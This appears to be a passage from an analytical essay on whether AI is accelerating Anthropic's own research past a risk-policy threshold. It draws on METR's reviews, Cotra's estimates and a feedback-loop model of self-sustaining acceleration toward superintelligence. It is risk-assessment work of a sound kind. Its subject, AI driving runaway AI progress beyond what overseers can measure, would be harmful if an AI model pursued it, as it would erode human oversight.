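On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Both can be true because the threshold marks the point at which research begins to speed up, and the danger would come from what follows.

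Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the study and had seen only the public version.

The main estimate of 1.9 is slightly below the doubling that the policy requires. It is also measured against the average rate over a baseline that may include faster and slower periods, while the policy requires a doubling of the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's best stretch before October 2025 was 20% faster than the average, the ratio falls to about 1.6.

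The other comparison gives a similar result. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, progress without AI would now be about 1.18 times the old rate, and the current rate of 1.9 is only 1.6 times that. The estimate that includes all developers' models is lower still. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

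The observations alone leave the question open, since METR's confidence interval is consistent with roughly an even chance that the pace had more than doubled relative to the baseline. But Anthropic's expectations also count under the policy. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Someone who accepts that finding and a current pace of 1.9 should expect a doubling soon, so Cotra's reading is the better one. A company that acts at a 5% probability of a crossing, as in the earlier cost example, would have had reason to act by August at the latest.

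### Why the distance was hard to see

Although extrapolation did fairly well for METR's time horizons, it is of little help with this threshold, which measures a change in the rate at which abilities grow. A trend line with constant growth can't predict such a change, because the current rate divided by the past rate is 1 however far the line extends.

Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, whose 2025 estimate of the growth in time horizons held up well, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. METR's figure of 1.9 times is a 90% increase over the normal pace, three times the 30% increase at the top of Greenblatt's range. This doesn't quite refute his forecast, because METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3. The AI 2027 scenario had predicted faster progress than occurred on most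 measures, but it places the acceleration several months later than METR found it.

Tests of individual skills had also stopped being useful. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, models had saturated most tests of autonomy, and Anthropic's argument relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey. In August, Anthropic lowered its confidence in its own conclusion, partly because of this saturation.

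Measuring the pace of progress directly takes a long time. Suppose an index normally rises by 12 points a year and a typical model's score is 3 points off the trend. If progress doubles, the newest model will be 3 points above the old trend after three months, which is within the usual scatter. After a year it will be 12 points above, clearly outside that scatter. But at the doubled rate in the policy's example, effective compute triples during each quarter spent waiting for certainty. Epoch AI also warns that more frequent model releases can look like faster progress, and checks its results by interpolating between record-setting models.

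A yearly average is also a poor measure of the current pace. If the pace rose steadily from 1 in October 2025 and averaged 1.9 over the year, it had reached 2.8 by the end. If one unusually good model produced most of the gain and progress then returned to normal, the pace at the end was about 1. Anthropic might be far past the threshold in the first case and well below it in the second.

Outsiders also had less information about Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that, from the released models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models rule that out. In August, Anthropic disclosed one of them, Model 2, which it had no plans to release. Forecasters who relied on public scores were therefore working from old data, and a better curve-fitting method would not have corrected for that.

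The cause of the acceleration is the most disputed part. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, but other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025. METR could not publish its main reasons for attributing the present acceleration to AI because Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. The 80% figure is therefore an informed opinion that nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check.

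### From doubled progress to faster researchers

Doubling AI progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' speed. Cotra explains why step by step, and the numbers come from the policy's own example.

In a normal year, computing power and better methods each contribute a factor of 3. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3) in the 81-fold growth, which means improving three times as fast as usual. Cotra estimates this speedup at about 2.5 to 3 times, and widens the range to between 2 and 3 because of uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

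Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that

rate of improvement in methods = constant × √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour, so Cotra's range of 2 to 3 for the rate becomes 4 to 9 for labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows only as fast as before, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help from AI. Allowing for several months of this, Cotra guesses that the labour speed-up needed today is about tenfold.

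The same two assumptions, without the adjustment for harder ideas, convert the other estimates:

| Overall progress | Improvement in methods | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 times (low end of Greenblatt's forecast) | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 1.3 times (high end) | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.5 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1.9 times (METR's main measurement) | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
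| 2 times (the threshold) | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 therefore corresponds to researchers working 2.6 to 25 times faster. The result is also sensitive to the choice of a square root. If labour counted for a third and experiments for two thirds, a tripling would take 27 times the labour; with the shares reversed, it would take about five times.

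Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Having ten times as many researchers would be a smaller gain, because ten people working in parallel get less done than one person with ten times as long. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, close to Cotra's figure. METR has already criticised a staff survey on the same subject, which makes that agreement less reassuring.

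Other evidence suggests a lower figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), also at METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, researchers must be more than twice as productive, though some colleagues disagree. By the formula above, a twofold labour speed-up raises overall progress by only about 20%, so even if Kwa is right, the code figures alone don't show that Anthropic is near the threshold.

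In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the labour speed-up at about 1.55 times and considered a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. A factor of 1.55 corresponds to 12% faster progress. Either researchers sped up enormously between April and October, or at least one estimate was badly wrong. Much of the difference may come from what people mean by a speed-up from AI. Redwood Research uses a strict definition, under which a fourfold speed-up means that the company would do just as well without AI if its technical staff could fit four hours of work into each hour.

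### Whether a feedback loop creates a tipping point

AI that improves AI research creates a positive feedback loop, so Anthropic's threshold is the chosen threshold most likely to coincide with a real change in how a system behaves. In a July note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new economic model of whether this feedback could be strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining.

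A simple equation shows what that would involve. Let g be the pace of progress. Staff and computing power grow at a rate n regardless of what AI contributes. Each unit of progress uses up easy ideas, which slows research by an amount b, and also produces better AI assistants, which speed it up by an amount a. Then

dg/dt = g × (n − (b − a) × g)

As long as a is smaller than b, the pace settles at n ÷ (b − a). Without AI's help it would settle at n ÷ b, so the speed-up is 1 ÷ (1 − a/b):

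| Share of the drag that AI offsets (a/b) | Speed-up once the pace settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 100% or more | No settled pace; progress keeps accelerating |

This system has a tipping point at a = b, where AI's help fully makes up for ideas getting harder to find. The facts of research determine where that point is. Anthropic's threshold is at 50%, and the factor of two is a chosen number. On this model, it works as an alert set below the tipping point, which fits METR's description of it as an early warning. How much warning it gives depends on how quickly a/b rises as AI takes over more of the work, and nobody has published a measurement of that.

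Critical slowing down doesn't occur in this equation, though it could in principle, because this system has a resting state, unlike a series of test scores. After a small disturbance, the pace returns to its resting state at the rate n, the growth rate of staff and computing power, which doesn't depend on a. Recovery is therefore just as fast when AI offsets 90% of the drag as when it offsets none, and the fluctuations are no larger in proportion to the pace. As AI offsets more of the drag, the resting state moves upward but stays just as stable, until it ceases to exist at the tipping point.

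A more detailed model might behave differently, but the signal would still be impractical because Anthropic produces only a few major AI models a year, far too few to estimate variance or autocorrelation. The pace is a much better indicator, since in this model it rises from 2 to 4 to 10 times normal as the tipping point approaches. But the pace takes time to respond to changes. If staff and computing power together double research inputs every year, it takes about 17 months to cover most of the distance to a new settled value, so a measured speed-up of 1.9 could understate the effect of the AI help already in place.

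Cotra warns in the post that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That requires a/b to be at least 100%, or to reach that level soon. Chip shortages, or experiments that take weeks however fast the researchers think, could keep a/b lower. METR looked for such bottlenecks with access to Anthropic's data, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Outsiders therefore have METR's conclusion but can't estimate a/b themselves.
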